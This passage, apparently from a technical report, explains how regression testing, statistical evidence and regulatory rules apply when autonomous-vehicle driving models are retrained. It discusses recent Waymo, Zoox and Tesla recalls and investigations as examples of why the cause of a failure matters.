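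An average score hides such regressions. Suppose an old detector misses 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test and a new one misses 80. The new detector scores better, but 60 of the pedestrians it misses may be ones that the old detector found. If all 60 are among the 300 wheelchair users in the test, the new detector misses at least a fifth of that group. The update report should therefore list every encounter that the old version passed and the new one failed.

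### How much earlier evidence carries over

Under the UN group's draft, a manufacturer that has revalidated a retrained model must release it under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. Some earlier evidence can stay, depending on what changed:

| Change | Test again | Evidence that can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained | Missed encounters for each group, threshold, calibration, then the whole car in closed loop | Brake tests |
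| Planner's reward or training simulator changed | All types of encounter in closed loop, including in a second simulator | Detector tests |
| Base model, compression or sampling settings changed | The complete planner on the car's own computer | Tests of an independent checker with unchanged inputs |
| End-to-end network retrained | The whole chain from camera to path | Brake tests, road data on how often encounters occur |
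| ODD extended, same model | Encounters in the new conditions | Results for the old conditions |

For the retrained model itself, earlier test results help less than one might expect. The new version's failure rate has an upper limit:

$$P(\text{new fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{new fails where old passes})$$

Suppose the limit is $10^{-4}$ failures per encounter, and the old version's failure rate has been shown to be at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$ by 60,000 encounters without a failure. New failures can then add at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$. To show that the new version stays within this, testers need another 60,000 encounters in which it never fails where the old one passed. Testing the new version from scratch would take only 30,000 encounters without a failure. The comparison also combines two results, each with 95 per cent confidence, so it guarantees only 90 per cent confidence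 overall.

Developers can save much of this work by finding where the versions behave differently. They feed the new version the inputs from the old version's 60,000 test encounters and compare the plans. If the two versions choose the same action at every step of an encounter, the new version would have driven exactly as the old one did, so the old result still applies. If they differ in 1 per cent of encounters, developers have to rerun only those 600 in closed loop.

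Comparing two versions of a model on old encounters works best for small changes, such as a new rule for school buses. A fully retrained network will rarely produce identical outputs, so the team has to decide how large a difference to ignore, and small differences can add up over an encounter. For a generative planner, both versions also need the same random numbers. The comparison can't reveal failures in kinds of scenes the old encounters don't contain.

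### Three recent failures

The public record of most failures describes what the car did, and sometimes which driving function was at fault, but rarely how the model was trained.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because their software could let them pass a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA had opened an investigation that October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stop beside a bus and then drive around its front. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position.

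Waymo's remedy was a software update, but Austin's school district reported that five of the 19 violations it had counted since the start of the school year took place in November, after Waymo had told it about software changes. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. At least three explanations fit the public facts. Perception may have missed the signals, the software may have lost track of them when they went out of view, or the planner may have treated the bus as an ordinary obstacle to drive around. Each would require a different fix and a different regression test. Crash reporting can also miss such violations, because a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in a crash report.

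The robotaxi company Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one of its empty cars collided with another car in Las Vegas. Zoox attributed the risk to inaccurate prediction of the other car's movement and updated the software. The public doesn't know whether the predictor was a fixed-output or generative model, or whether its training data lacked similar cases. Other developers can therefore add the scenario to their tests but can't tell whether their own type of predictor shares the weakness.

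In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, citing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there. NHTSA didn't say in its notice whether Tesla retrained the network, changed map data or added a rule. A change limited to one junction would be easy to test, but it wouldn't fix a general weakness in reading traffic lights.

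More is known about the type of model in this case, since Tesla uses an end-to-end network, but that doesn't identify the cause. The network may have missed the red light, matched it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and planned to drive on. NHTSA also has to consider whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. To establish what the network itself got wrong, investigators would need to rerun the exact version on the recorded images.
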